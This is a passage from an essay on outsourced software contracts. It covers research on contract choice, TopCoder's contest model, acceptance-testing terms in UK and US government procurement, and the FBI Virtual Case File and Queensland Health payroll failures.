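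This finding is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that contracts reveal what people could specify, and it also fits poorly with the 2003 study of 93 projects. It doesn't quite refute the idea, because the parties chose the contract before the work and managers rated the requirements afterwards. The parties may have expected stable requirements and been wrong. Gopal and Koka offer another explanation, that bargaining power, past dealings and competition between suppliers also influence the type of contract. If so, some clients got a fixed price for work that nobody could specify well because they had the power to insist on it.

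In the same study, the managers responsible for dealing with clients rated how flexible the two sides had been about payment, warranties, installation and testing, disputes, and project management when the written terms no longer fitted. They reported more flexibility where requirements were unstable, but flexibility did not differ significantly between contract types. Greater flexibility went with higher profit for the supplier under fixed-price contracts and with higher quality under time-and-materials contracts. In each case, its effect on the other outcome was negligible. So even with a fixed price, the written terms alone did not settle what the supplier had to deliver or how the client would test it.

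Fixed-price projects got better quality ratings overall, and projects with unstable requirements got worse ones. The ratings came from the supplier's own managers. For 46 projects the researchers could compare the ratings with records of faults, and better ratings went with fewer defects in acceptance testing and fewer requests for modifications, which makes the ratings more believable. They still don't establish that specifying work in advance improves the software. Earlier research that the study cites suggests that suppliers put their best people on fixed-price work, because the supplier pays for overruns, and better programmers alone could account for the difference.

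A supplier's reputation may also affect contract terms. Banerjee and Duflo (2000), in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, collected data on 230 projects by 125 Indian software firms. Both the original contracts and the outcomes after renegotiation varied with firm characteristics that plausibly reflect reputation. In Fink and Lichtenstein's summary, firms with weaker reputations were more likely to get fixed-price contracts. Two suppliers could therefore get different terms for work that was equally easy to specify.

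Renegotiation is also common, which limits how much anyone can infer from the original terms. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate by the research firm Gartner that clients and suppliers renegotiate about 75% of outsourcing relationships. They also cite figures from the consultancy KPMG for IT outsourcing deals signed in 2017, in which fixed-price contracts made up over 49% of the value and time-and-materials contracts 2%. Clients evidently still ask for fixed prices even though they often renegotiate later.

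None of these studies can show that a better specification causes a better result. In each, the parties chose the contract, the supplier and the amount of detail, often together, and nobody had the same system built twice under different terms. The studies of the bank relied only on contracts, so they can't show whether the software did what the bank wanted. They also seem to draw on overlapping sets of contracts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

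### Whether modularity made work easier to hand over

Parnas argued that suppliers could work separately if each module hid its own decisions. Fink and colleagues collected some indirect evidence on this from the bank's contracts, though for another purpose. Their analysis assumed that the price influenced the choice of contract, and they worried that the choice of contract might influence the price. To check, they needed a factor that would affect the price but not depend on the contract, and they chose how closely each new system was connected to the bank's other systems.

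One of the researchers rated every system from 1, for a single module with a simple specification and no connections to other systems, to 5, for several modules with badly defined interfaces to the rest of the bank. More connected systems cost more because someone had to analyse the possible interactions, specify the inputs and outputs, and test the connections. When the researchers used these ratings to predict the price, systems with higher predicted prices still had contracts that settled less in advance, which implies that more connected systems had less complete contracts, other things being equal.

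The check assumes that connections affect the contract only by raising the price. It seems at least as likely that they affect it directly, because the parties could not write a full specification for a system whose interfaces nobody had defined. That would undermine the check but support Parnas's view that clear interfaces make work easier to assign. The ratings are too crude to show which explanation is right, since they combine the number of modules, the state of the interfaces and the complexity of the specification in a single number.

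Separate teams may also need to coordinate a good deal even when the boundaries between their work are clear. Srikanth and Puranam, in *Integrating Distributed Work* (2011), surveyed 126 business processes that companies had moved offshore. Processes that depended heavily on work that stayed onshore performed worse, though companies could reduce the damage by investing in coordination. Some companies designed the work so that the two sites needed to talk less, and some gave them better ways to talk. A third method, which the paper called tacit coordination, relied on knowledge that people at both sites already shared. The survey covered business processes in general, so the result applies to software only by analogy. But it suggests that modular design is one of several ways to coordinate separate teams, and that companies do not rely on it alone.

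A study by Tiwana (2010) of 120 outsourced projects, which Fink and Lichtenstein summarise, similarly found that informal control through shared norms could substitute for control based on results, regardless of the type of contract. A client that knows its supplier well may therefore be able to manage with a weaker specification than one dealing with a stranger.

### TopCoder and software by contest

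TopCoder, an American company, built a business in which clients and suppliers were strangers to each other. Its founder, Jack Hughes, got the idea from programmers at his previous firm, who relaxed during long projects by racing to code something unrelated. According to Xconomy's *TopCoder* (2009), an agreement not to compete with the firm's new owner restricted TopCoder to non-commercial college contests for about its first two years. It then tried to build commercial software by turning each stage of development into a competition.

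TopCoder typically divided a client's system into components and held a design contest for each. The winning design became the specification for a second contest, in which programmers submitted finished code. Reviewers scored the entries against a checklist and ran tests on them, and the best entries won prizes. This was close to a pure market in specified modules. A programmer could win without meeting the client, and worked almost entirely from the written documents and the answers to questions posted during the contest.

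In *Two's company, three's a crowd* (2014), Stol and Fitzgerald followed one client, a multinational they call Tech Platform Inc., through this process. Slides on the case from INSTICC (2022), a conference organiser, describe the client as a cloud computing company with 50,000 employees. Its field engineers used a stand-alone program for migration work, and the company wanted TopCoder's members to turn this program into a web application with 128 panels. The job seemed to suit the method, since the old program already showed much of what the new one had to do.

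The contests still cost the company much more than it had expected. Its staff spent far more effort than planned on preparing specifications and answering contestants' questions. Running the contests, reviewing the entries and resolving quality problems also took considerable time. An employee who is unsure what a panel should do can ask a colleague, but for the contests the company had to write such details down in advance. The questions presumably came where it had left something out.

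The contests also required the company to finish the specification before the design and the design before the code. Its own developers used an agile approach, building software in short cycles and revising the requirements as they went, so someone had to fit the results of one process into the other.

This was one project at one company, and a client with more practice might write specifications for contests more cheaply. The supply of programmers was also smaller than TopCoder's size suggested. According to the INSTICC slides, it had over a million members, but fewer than 0.5% were active developers.

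*Two's company, three's a crowd* concludes that crowdsourcing works better for simpler, standalone tasks. Stol and Fitzgerald say crowds are particularly good at tagging images. The instructions for tagging a photograph can fit in a sentence, and a wrong tag on one photograph doesn't affect the others. But the 128 panels all belonged to one application, so a contestant who misread the specification for one panel could cause trouble for those building the others.

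## Acceptance tests as contract terms

TopCoder's reviewers decided which entries won, but under an ordinary contract the client and supplier have to agree on how to decide whether the software is good enough. They can write acceptance tests into the contract, along with acceptance criteria, which are the conditions the software has to meet to pass.

The two sides also need to agree on who writes the tests, how many defects the client will accept, what happens if the client never replies, and whether it can still reject the software after paying. Governments publish many of their contracts, so public purchasing offers good examples of how lawyers answer these questions.

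The UK government's *Model Services Contract* (2023) is a template for complex services worth more than £20 million. Its testing terms are in *Schedule 14 (Testing Procedures)* (2023), which the Department for Work and Pensions used in a May 2025 contract with the company Route 101. In the September 2025 version, testing is in Schedule 10, for which UK government guidance (2025) describes much the same procedure.

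### From the test plan to the certificate

The supplier drafts almost all the test documents and the client approves them. The supplier writes a test strategy within 20 working days of the contract taking effect. The strategy sets out each side's representatives, the technical environments the tests need and the procedure for recording defects. At least 20 working days before a round of testing, the supplier submits a test plan with the timetable, the requirements under test and the criteria for passing. The client can insist on reasonable changes but can't unreasonably refuse or delay approval. At least 10 working days before testing, the supplier adds the scripts, the test data and the expected results.

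The parties therefore settle most of the detail after the client has signed. The contract lists criteria for the most important milestones, such as the one that lets a service go into operation. In the Route 101 contract, though, nearly all of these criteria are limits on defects, and the parties set the actual numbers later, in a test plan. By then the client has chosen its supplier and has less bargaining power. The UK government guidance suggests negotiating the test strategy, and possibly parts of the test plans, while suppliers are still bidding.

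The supplier must state how closely the test data resembles live data. If it asks the client for data, it must also propose an alternative in case the client can't provide any in time. Real data can expose errors in the specification as well as in the code. For example, if a client records discounts as negative lines, testing with a sample of its invoices would show that the invoice module rejects those lines.

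The supplier checks the software internally and then runs the agreed tests in front of the client's witnesses. The witnesses cannot run tests themselves, but they can log defects, write their own reports and make the supplier demonstrate each fix before anyone closes the defect.

The UK government's schedule sorts defects into five levels.

| Level | Kind of defect | Effect on the milestone |
|---|---|---|
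| 1 | Crash, data loss, corruption or another condition the system can't recover from | Client must refuse the certificate |
| 2 | Unusable component, missing or unexpected function that affects the test, or harm to another part of the service, with no practicable workaround | Client must refuse the certificate |
| 3 | Unusable component, missing or unexpected function, or an effect elsewhere, with a practicable workaround | Counts towards the limit |
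| 4 | Incorrect function with a simple workaround and no effect elsewhere | Counts towards the limit |
| 5 | Minor problem that needs no workaround | Counts towards the limit |

If the only defects are at levels 3 to 5 and within the limit, the client must normally issue the milestone certificate, which entitles the supplier to payment. The supplier must still plan how to deal with the remaining defects. If these defects exceed the limit, the client may issue a conditional certificate, usually after the two sides agree on a repair plan. The client can also recover from the supplier the reasonable extra cost of retesting.

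In US federal purchasing, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FAR Overhaul* classes a defect as critical if it is likely to endanger people or prevent a vital mission, major if it is likely to cause failure or materially reduce usability for the intended purpose, and minor otherwise. Officials should ordinarily reject work with a critical or major defect that the contractor can't correct on schedule, but they can accept it for reasons such as urgency, in return for a lower price or something else of value. If they accept it on condition of later repairs, they should generally withhold at least the estimated cost of those repairs plus the related profit. The overhaul has replaced the old regulation on an interim basis while officials turn it into formal rules, according to Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*.

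### A schedule for the invoice module

A small contract needs a much shorter schedule. Here is a possible one, with invented figures, for the client whose accounts round tax once per invoice.

| Term | What the parties agree |
|---|---|
| Criteria | The module meets the interface specification; both sides sign the tests with the contract |
| Data | 200 of the client's past invoices, with totals its accounts department has checked, and 20 invented ones, including three lines of £1.11 |
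| Environment | A copy of the client's server |
| Test period | The client runs the tests within 10 working days of delivery |
| Severe defect | The module crashes or departs from the specification in a way that has no practicable workaround |
| Minor defect | Any other departure from the specification |
| Pass mark | No severe and at most five minor defects |
| Retest | The supplier has 10 working days for repairs, then the client reruns every test; the supplier pays for any further retest |
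| Conditional acceptance | With more than five minor defects, the client may accept and withhold the cost of repairs |
| Silence | If the client reports no result, the supplier sends a reminder; acceptance follows 10 working days later |
| Live use | Counts as acceptance after 20 working days |
| Payment | 80% on acceptance, 20% after 90 days |
| Warranty | For 12 months the supplier corrects any departure from the specification free of charge, even one the tests missed |
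| Rejection | After two failed retests the client may reject the module and pay nothing |

Suppose the supplier delivers the module that rounds tax on each line. It calculates 66p of tax on three lines of £1.11 and fails the rounding check in the interface specification, so the parties have no reason to argue about whether it has a defect.

The client and the supplier can still argue about how serious the defect is. The client calls it severe because its books no longer agree. The supplier replies that the defect is minor because a clerk can correct a penny by hand, and that the module passes because the contract allows four more minor defects.

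Both positions are reasonable. A clerk could correct ten invoices a week but not ten thousand a day, and the interface specification doesn't give the invoice volume. To classify the defect, someone has to know how the client uses the module, so the parties are arguing about the client's intent again despite the precise specification.

The client and the supplier may also disagree about how many defects there are. If 60 of the 200 old invoices come out a penny wrong, the client can log 60 minor defects, and the supplier can say that they all come from one mistake.

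The UK schedule resolves such arguments mostly in the client's favour. The client decides, acting reasonably, whether a workaround is practicable, and it may treat the combined effect of several small defects as exceeding the limit. If the parties can't agree on a defect's class, they use a fast-track dispute procedure. The invoice client could avoid the argument by writing "any wrong tax or total is a severe defect" into the schedule, but only for defects it anticipates. A limit of zero defects would also avoid the argument, but a misspelling in the manual could then hold up the whole payment, and a supplier would probably charge more for that risk.

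### When silence or use counts as acceptance

Many contracts protect the supplier from a client that never decides whether to accept the software by treating it as accepted after a certain time, which lawyers call deemed acceptance. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023) is a US clause for commercial purchases. Its version for work paid by the hour presumes acceptance 60 days after delivery unless the contract specifies otherwise. Under the US quality rules, officials must also reject work promptly and give reasons, because work rejected late may legally count as accepted.

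Commercial software contracts often treat live use as acceptance too. Suppliers argue that a client shouldn't run its business on software for a year while refusing to pay for it. Similarly, in sales of goods between businesses under English law, a buyer accepts the goods by doing something inconsistent with the seller's ownership, or by keeping them beyond a reasonable time without rejecting them. It is less clear whether that rule covers downloaded software, so a written clause is safer for both sides.

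Deemed acceptance can bind a client that hasn't chosen to accept the software. The licence for its old invoicing program may run out before the tests finish, so the client has to use the new one or stop sending invoices. A rounding error may go unnoticed until an accountant reconciles the books at the end of the quarter, and by then the 60 days may have passed. The 20 days of live use and the reminder in the invoice schedule reduce these risks without letting the client delay forever. The UK schedule has no deemed acceptance, and the supplier has to wait for a certificate.

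### What the client can do after acceptance

Acceptance usually triggers payment, but its effect on the client's other rights varies. Under the UK schedule, a certificate entitles the supplier to payment, but the supplier still bears the risk that the work is defective, and the client can reject the work later. Under the UK government guidance, departments "should never 'accept' a service" and should instead give it authority to proceed.

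Acceptance in American government contracts is closer to a purchase. The government acknowledges that the work conforms to the contract and takes ownership. Under the commercial clause, it can still demand repairs within a reasonable time after it found the defect or should have found it. The contractor warrants that the product is fit for the purpose described in the contract, but isn't liable for the wider losses a defect causes unless an express warranty covers them. For work paid by the hour, the government can usually demand corrections for six months after accepting the last delivery. It pays for the time spent on corrections at the hourly rate minus the contractor's profit, which the clause sets at 10% by default.

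The Federal Acquisition Regulation also protects the government's rights over latent defects, those that a reasonable inspection would not have revealed. A client that tested the invoice module with a single line of £1.11 might want to call the rounding error latent, but the supplier could answer that any reasonable inspection would have included an invoice with more than one line. A weak test that missed the error could therefore also make it harder for the client to complain afterwards.

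A written warranty avoids that argument if it applies regardless of acceptance, as the US rules generally require. Suppliers charge for the extra risk, so the rules direct officials to weigh the price against, among other things, how hard it is to detect defects before acceptance. That difficulty makes software a strong candidate for a warranty.

### Who should write and run the tests

A client's own tests should come closest to its intent, since its staff know that the accounts round once per invoice. But clients make mistakes, and some don't know how to test software. For *Experience Report*, Xia, Lo and colleagues interviewed ten managers and team leaders at a large Chinese outsourcing company that tests software for other firms, and surveyed 140 of its testers. One manager said that clients' test cases were sometimes wrong and contradicted the requirements. Another described clients who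 could say only that the eventual users should be satisfied.

The supplier knows the software better than the client does and can write tests sooner. But if it has misread the specification, it will probably repeat the mistake in the tests. A supplier that wrongly believes tax should be rounded on each line will calculate the expected totals that way too, and its module will pass. The client's approval of the test plan is meant to catch such errors, but it works only if someone at the client checks the arithmetic.

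US rules allow that weakness for simple purchases. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *12.402 Acceptance*, the standard commercial terms are written for cases where the government relies on the contractor's assurances, which generally suits products that aren't complex. For small purchases, officials deciding whether to run their own tests must consider the intended use, the possible losses, the cost of inspection and how likely the contractor is to correct faults without a dispute.

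A third party has less reason than the supplier to want the software to pass, and doesn't share the supplier's assumptions, but it may not know the client's business. In the survey by Xia and colleagues, 78 of the 140 testers said that working in an unfamiliar field was a challenge. About a fifth of the company's projects used tests that the client had already written, and in about three-fifths the client's testers and the outside testers designed the tests together. Joint design also seems most sensible for the invoice module, because the accounts department can supply the right totals and a professional tester can think to test the 1,000-line invoice.

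The study covers one company and doesn't compare how many defects each arrangement found. Because of clients' privacy policies, the outside testers mostly tested the finished program and rarely saw the source code, so they had little chance to judge whether another programmer could understand it.

### Paying for what the tests measure

A module can pass every acceptance test and still be insecure or expensive to maintain. The invoice module might have the 20% tax rate typed into forty places, which nobody would notice until the rate changed. It might also copy each invoice to a file that anyone on the network can read. That would break the "no side effects" line of the specification, but every total would still be correct. If payment depends on the totals, a supplier short of time has a reason to neglect maintainability and security.

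In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out when this problem is bad enough that a client shouldn't pay for measured results at all. They begin with proposals to pay teachers based on test scores, which critics feared would make teachers neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina had even given her geography classes the answers to statewide tests to improve her own performance rating.

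In their model, put in terms of software, a supplier divides its time between m hours of measured work, such as the functions the tests cover, and h hours of work that nobody can measure, such as security. The client sees a measure x, which rises with m apart from some random error, and pays

β + αx,

where β is a fixed sum and α is the reward for measured results. The supplier's effort costs it the same whichever task it works on. Two further assumptions do most of the work. The supplier will put in a certain number of hours without any reward for results, dividing them as the client asks, and the software is worthless to the client if h is zero.

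The best value of α is then zero. With any positive α, an hour on measured work raises the supplier's pay and an hour on security doesn't, so the supplier spends no time on security and the software is worthless. With a negative α, measured work would lower the supplier's pay, so it would stop doing that work. With α at zero, the client can ask for, say, 30 hours on functions and 10 on security. The result holds even if x is perfectly accurate and the supplier doesn't mind risk.

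The conclusion is less drastic when the tasks compete less completely. If the supplier does some of both and is indifferent to risk, the best reward is

α = Bₘ − kBₕ,

where Bₘ and Bₕ are what another hour of each kind of work is worth to the client, and k is the number of hours the supplier takes away from unmeasured work for each hour it adds to measured work. If another hour on functions is worth £100, another hour on security is worth £150 and k is one half, the reward for measured work should be £25 and not £100. If the tasks help each other, k is negative and the reward should be above £100. That could happen when a supplier has to pass ten rounds of tests on the same code and finds that tidy code saves it time.

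The model's fixed payment is closer to a salary or hourly pay than to a fixed-price contract, because the supplier receives it regardless of the measured results. A fixed price that depends on acceptance tests ties payment closely to measured work. The argument therefore gives clients a reason to pay by the hour when security or maintainability is vital and they can't check it. This adds to the reasons involving uncertain requirements from the studies of contract choice.

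This reason isn't decisive. A supplier paid by the hour may work slowly, and it is optimistic to assume that it will divide its time as the client asks. In the model, the supplier also chooses its effort only once, with no reputation to protect and no hope of another contract. A script that the client will run once and throw away is worth something even if nobody could maintain it. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence that fits their theory, but all of it comes from industries other than software. For example, electronics firms were more likely to employ their own salespeople, instead of using independent representatives, where individual sales were hard to measure.

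Their paper also suggests ways to limit the damage while keeping acceptance tests. Strong rewards for output are safer when the person doing the work also owns the asset that neglect would harm. A supplier that has agreed to maintain the invoice module for five years at a fixed annual fee is in a similar position, because it will have to find those forty tax rates itself. A client can also give the hard-to-measure work to somebody else, such as a security reviewer paid by the day. This works less well for maintainability, because clear code depends on the programmer who writes it, and a reviewer who arrives at the end can only ask for a rewrite.

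Another option is to control how the supplier works. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, complex items have qualities "not wholly visible in the end item", and officials check these in stages while the contractor is still working. A software client could reserve the right to read the code each month, but it would need someone able to understand it.

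## Outsourced systems where acceptance testing failed

Even with agreed tests, a client finds it hard to act on the results when the software is late and badly needed. Official inquiries examined two such cases in detail. The FBI refused the first version of its Virtual Case File, a system for managing investigations, and later abandoned the project. The Australian state of Queensland launched a payroll system for its health workers in 2010, after testers had logged 2,422 defects.

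These projects went wrong in four ways: the specification omitted something the client needed, the client's wishes changed after the parties agreed on the specification, the people in charge relaxed a criterion after the tests found a fault, or the tests took place under conditions that differed from real use. A better specification would help with some of these failures but do little for the others.

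### The FBI's Virtual Case File

In 2001 FBI agents relied on paper files and a text-only system called Automated Case Support, in which uploading one document took 12 screens. Some staff avoided the system altogether, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization Project* (2005). In June 2001 the FBI hired Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), an American contractor, to put a web interface on this and other old applications. After the September 11 attacks, the FBI decided that a new interface was not enough and asked SAIC for a completely new system in which electronic case files would replace paper. FBI staff and contractors worked out what the system should do in a series of sessions in the first half of 2002. SAIC was to deliver the first version in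 December 2003.

The FBI paid SAIC its costs plus a fee that depended on performance. This type of contract is common when requirements are uncertain, but it obliges the supplier only to make its best effort. The FBI's contract set no firm completion milestones, no points at which to decide whether to continue and no penalties for delay. It also had no acceptance criteria, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Implementation of Virtual Case File* (2005). FBI officials had declined to write any, and one described the bureau's attitude as "I'll know it when I see it".

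In November 2003, FBI director Robert Mueller watched a demonstration of the software SAIC was building for the bureau. He later told senators that he had been impressed and had expected to install it soon (*Senate Hearing 109-76*). SAIC delivered the first version a month after the demonstration, and FBI staff immediately found 17 deficiencies.

The FBI and SAIC disagreed about what SAIC had delivered. A December 2002 contract modification required a version that the FBI could deploy a year later, but another in September 2003 left the length of the work "to be determined". FBI officials had also told SAIC that they would not count certain missing parts against it, which nobody could test because another contractor's hardware was late. SAIC therefore called its delivery a draft. FEDSIM, the government office that managed the contract for the FBI, replied that a draft did not meet the contract.

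### Separating faults from changes

In January 2004 FEDSIM told SAIC to correct the 17 deficiencies. SAIC answered that some of them were changes to the requirements, so FEDSIM arbitrated. It divided the deficiencies into 65 issues and, according to House Appropriations Committee staff, ruled that 20 were changes by the client and the rest were faults for SAIC to fix.

The FBI's original complaints included that a screen showed "State" instead of "State/Province/Territory" and that users could not search for people by specialty and job title. If the requirements had said only that agents must be able to find other staff, SAIC could have called a search by job title a new request, while the FBI could have argued that any useful search would include it.

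FEDSIM was not a neutral judge, since it represented the client and had sent the list of deficiencies itself. But it ruled against its own side on almost a third of the issues, which makes its division of them more believable. SAIC estimated that finishing the first version would cost another $56.5 million, of which only $4.7 million was for changes. That estimate presumably covered more than the 65 issues, so the two divisions don't match exactly, but both suggest that most of the work left in 2004 did not result from late changes by the FBI.

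Earlier changes may have done more damage. SAIC had won the contract because of its plan for the web interface, and the FBI then gave it a much larger job without a new competition. One project manager told the Justice Department's inspector general that the scope of the whole modernisation programme had grown by about 80%. While SAIC was designing the system, the FBI also took on more intelligence work, which the design did not cover. According to an unnamed official in Nextgov's *Virtual Case File a virtual bust* (2005), the software couldn't create electronic signatures, and nobody could add them. It is unclear whether the requirements had omitted signatures or SAIC had failed to provide them.

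In March 2004, FBI staff ran a more realistic test, taking invented investigations through the system from opening to closing, and found about 400 problems. They did not give SAIC the list because they did not want the company to think these were the only problems left. By then, the FBI was gathering evidence to decide whether to keep the software.

Some faults would not have shown up in any test of what the screens did. Engineers the FBI brought in that January listed 37 basic design flaws. One was that a server's backup sat directly underneath it, so a spilled can of soda could destroy both.

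The Aerospace Corporation, which reviewed the software independently, recommended discarding it and starting again with off-the-shelf products. The FBI ended the project in March 2005. Mueller put the loss at $104.5 million out of about $170 million, after subtracting unspent money and reusable equipment and services. SAIC thought the software was still useful, and its spokesman said in Route Fifty's *SAIC says FBI should deploy its case management system* (2005) that the FBI could put most of the functions into use within a year.

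### Queensland's health payroll

Queensland Health, the state's health department, had an ageing payroll system called LATTICE, and officials feared it would fail. IBM agreed to replace it with a temporary system built from two existing products, SAP and Workbrain. Workbrain had to apply the department's roughly 300 business rules for rosters, overtime and other pay.

Richard Chesterman, a retired judge, led the state's inquiry into the payroll system. His report, *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry* (2013), recounts that the parties allowed about a month to define the scope of the work. Another health organisation had taken three years over the same step for a successful personnel system. IBM started from a payroll system for the state's housing department and recorded the differences that Queensland Health described.

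IBM thought it had agreed to deliver what the resulting documents listed, while state officials thought it had agreed to deliver a working payroll system that would pay staff correctly even if the documents left out some of the rules. Chesterman concluded that a system built to the original scope would have failed entirely as a payroll. He called the officials' assumption grossly negligent, but he also criticised IBM for being content with a scope it must have known could not produce a functional system.

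Some later changes resulted from new legislation and new pay agreements rather than omissions, and these additions cost about A$3.4 million. The parties had mostly known that these changes were coming, but had expected to launch the system before it needed them.

### What the testers found

Queensland Health hired a testing firm, K. J. Ross & Associates, to run the acceptance tests in four phases. In the last two phases, between May 2009 and January 2010, the testers found 2,010 of the 2,422 defects. They classed 1,496 of those as major, a category that included any incorrect pay.

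IBM argued that such totals were misleading, and it was partly right, because some reports were duplicates or resulted from bad test data. Brett Cowan, who managed the last phase, estimated that about a fifth of the reports were false, while IBM's testing manager put false reports at 24% of the major defects. Even by IBM's figure, the last two phases had probably found more than a thousand major problems.

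In many of these, the system failed to do something that IBM's list of requirements did not mention. Queensland Health had never agreed to that list and told Cowan not to test against it. He worked with people who knew the pay rules, ran realistic cases and checked whether the system paid the right amount. He was validating the software against what the department needed, while IBM wanted him to verify it against the specification and insisted that only a failure to meet a communicated requirement counted as a defect.

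Chesterman sided with Cowan. To a nurse who gets the wrong pay, it makes no difference whether the rule was missing from the specification or the code. If Cowan had tested only against IBM's list, he would have found fewer of the problems that affected pay.

IBM's narrower definition is more reasonable for deciding who should pay for the repair, since a supplier can't price rules that nobody has told it about. But it is of little use to the client in deciding whether to launch. In practice, IBM agreed to fix any defect that affected net pay, without accepting that the contract required it to.

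### How the payroll got through

The project had clear criteria for acceptance testing. The system was to have no unresolved defects in the two worst classes, "showstopper" and "major", before each phase and again at the end. IBM also had to show that the system could finish its pay runs in time. The managers allowed the system to proceed four times when it had not met the agreed standard.

| Date | Criterion | Result | Decision |
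|---|---|---|---|
| December 2008 | Sunday pay run within 8 hours, Monday run within 6 | Sunday run passed; Monday run took over 10 hours | Let IBM continue |
| May 2009 | No showstoppers or major defects before phase 3 | Numerous major defects | Start phase 3 |
| September 2009 | No showstoppers or major defects before phase 4 | 11 major defects | Start phase 4 |
| December 2009 | No showstoppers or major defects at the end | Major defects remained | Replace the criterion |

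In the first case, a contract change of November 2008 provided that if IBM failed the pay-run test, the change would have no effect and IBM would be in default. The state's committee let IBM continue anyway. Chesterman called this a grave error because the state gave up its best chance to renegotiate the project.

In May 2009 the project board went further and agreed to disregard the existing language about severity and ask only whether the parties had to solve a problem before launch. In July officials reported that the parties had agreed to reclassify some major defects as less severe but top priority. The only justification in their briefing was that this would allow the next round of testing to begin.

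David Manfield, who gave the inquiry an expert opinion, said that changing a defect's class is generally acceptable if the managers document the reason and the board considers it. A workaround may make the defect less harmful. But he also said that there is good reason to define the classes in advance, that any change to them is "a signal for caution", and that in a project of this size it was a cause of great concern.

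The parties relaxed the acceptance criteria for the last time on 24 December 2009, after IBM said that the rule against major defects would keep it from meeting the deadline. The new rule required the system to have no showstoppers and a "comprehensive management plan" for any other defects. According to the state Auditor-General's report, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Outstanding Success or Nightmare Payroll System*, the board believed that a number of the major defects had acceptable workarounds and would not cause incorrect pay.

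In his final report, in January 2010, Cowan said the state could either delay the launch to test the whole system fully, or launch and repair the defects while staff depended on it for their pay. He warned of many problems in use, but said nobody could tell how many or how serious they would be. Manfield told the inquiry he had never seen "such an unequivocal sign of distress in a project". The state launched the system in March.

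### Why the client kept saying yes

The state's officials had reasons to avoid a confrontation. In August 2008 their outside lawyer advised a formal notice of breach, but senior officials preferred to negotiate. In January 2009 Bill Doak of IBM warned that if the state began a legal dispute, IBM would stop the project and concentrate on the dispute. He later said he had meant that IBM would move staff to prepare its case. That June the state agreed to pay about A$9 million more for a clarified scope and a later launch date. The original estimate for the whole replacement had been about A$6 million.

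Officials also feared that LATTICE, the old system, would collapse and leave nobody paid. This argument for going live grew stronger with each delay as LATTICE aged. Chesterman wrote that the state was eventually "left with no choice" but to launch a poor system. He also wrote that if the parties had heeded Cowan's warnings, the new system ought not to have gone live when it did. These statements are hard to reconcile unless LATTICE could have lasted a few more months, which the officials doubted.

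### Testing something other than the real payroll

The parties had specified a pay-run test with about 70,000 employees, but a run in late November 2008 covered only 59,193 and still took 10 hours 40 minutes. The test also left out retrospective adjustments, such as corrections to an earlier fortnight's pay. To allow for that, the parties had shortened the time limits from 12 hours to 8 for the Sunday run and from 8 hours to 6 for the Monday run. The shorter limits were a sensible way to compensate for an unrealistic test, but they became useless once the committee stopped insisting on them.

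A more serious difference was between the version that IBM had fully tested and the one that staff eventually used. IBM had to test each part of the system, and then the parts together, before acceptance testing. The state accepted IBM's report on those tests in May 2009, but programmers then changed the software repeatedly to add functions and fix defects. Cowan asked IBM to repeat the full tests. He said John Gower of IBM told him that the tests had been signed off and IBM would not go back to them.

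IBM's testing manager said the company had retested the parts that changed and those it expected the changes to affect. Retesting this way saves a lot of time but works only if somebody correctly predicts which parts a change will affect, and this system had changed hundreds of times. The parties never ran a complete test of the final software with all its parts connected, and neither did the builders of the Mars Climate Orbiter. Chesterman thought it likely, and "no higher than that", that the earlier testing had been inadequate or that nobody had properly performed it on the version that went live.

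Many health workers received the wrong pay or none at all after the launch. IBM blamed problems outside the software. Chesterman accepted that some existed, but found that the system itself had contributed materially to the pay errors. Ross (2013), writing for the testing firm and welcoming its vindication, quotes Chesterman's estimate that the system would cost a further A$1.2 billion over eight years, including the cost of running it as well as repairing it. According to iTnews' *Qld Govt to apologise to health workers*, the government promised its health staff a written apology.

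### Which failures a better specification could have prevented

Queensland is the clearer example of an omission, and a better specification would have helped a great deal there. It did not necessarily have to list every pay rule. Early in the project an official, Janette Jones, wrote that pay should be at least about as accurate as under the old system, LATTICE. The state could have turned this into a criterion by requiring the new system to pay each person what LATTICE paid for the same hours, apart from a list of agreed differences. IBM said that LATTICE needed manual corrections too, so somebody would have had to investigate the mismatches. But the comparison could have exposed a missing rule even if nobody had remembered it.

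The FBI's project is the main example of a customer changing what it wanted. Nobody writing a specification in June 2001 could have anticipated the attacks that September. But the Justice Department's Inspector General concluded that full requirements and firm milestones would have reduced the damage from such changes. They would at least have made it easier to tell a changed requirement from a fault. In November 2002, when the FBI thought its requirements were complete, a Justice Department official suggested moving to a fixed price. SAIC and the FBI both objected, and the requirements turned out not to be detailed enough anyway.

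A small later project suggests that firmer requirements can help. In mid-2004 the FBI and SAIC agreed on a requirements document that would stay unchanged until December and covered only the electronic approval of documents. SAIC delivered that part, and the staff of the House Appropriations Committee report that it was considered a complete success. They credit sound requirements, suitable milestones and close attention from senior managers. But the job was also much easier and involved the most mature part of the original software, so the requirements don't fully explain the success.

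The Queensland managers relaxed the limit of no major defects because they did not like the result, not because the limit was unclear. The poor specification made this easier, since an official could always argue that a defect was really a missing requirement. But even with a perfect specification, enforcing the limit would have meant telling ministers and unions that the new payroll was late again.

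When tests are unrealistic, improving the test plan helps more than improving the specification. Queensland's contract could have required a full test of the exact version going live, repeated after any later change. IBM would probably have charged more for that, and the state would still have had to enforce the requirement.

### Did acceptance testing do its job?

One could argue that acceptance testing worked in both cases. The FBI found out within weeks that the Virtual Case File was not ready, so its agents never had to depend on it. Cowan plainly told Queensland that its payroll was not ready either. On this view, testing gave both clients the information they needed, and the failure in Queensland was a bad decision made despite that information.

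This is mostly right about Queensland but less reassuring about the FBI, which had spent about $105 million on the system by May 2004. Because the contract reimbursed SAIC's costs, refusing the software did not get that money back. One official thought that the FBI could have stopped in March or September 2003, when problems were already visible, if the contract had included firm checkpoints. Cowan regarded acceptance testing as a way to give users confidence, and thought that hundreds of serious defects at that stage meant the earlier tests had failed.

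The FBI was also in a better position to refuse its new system because the old one, Automated Case Support, was obsolete but still worked. Queensland's officials did not trust their old payroll system, LATTICE, to keep paying people.

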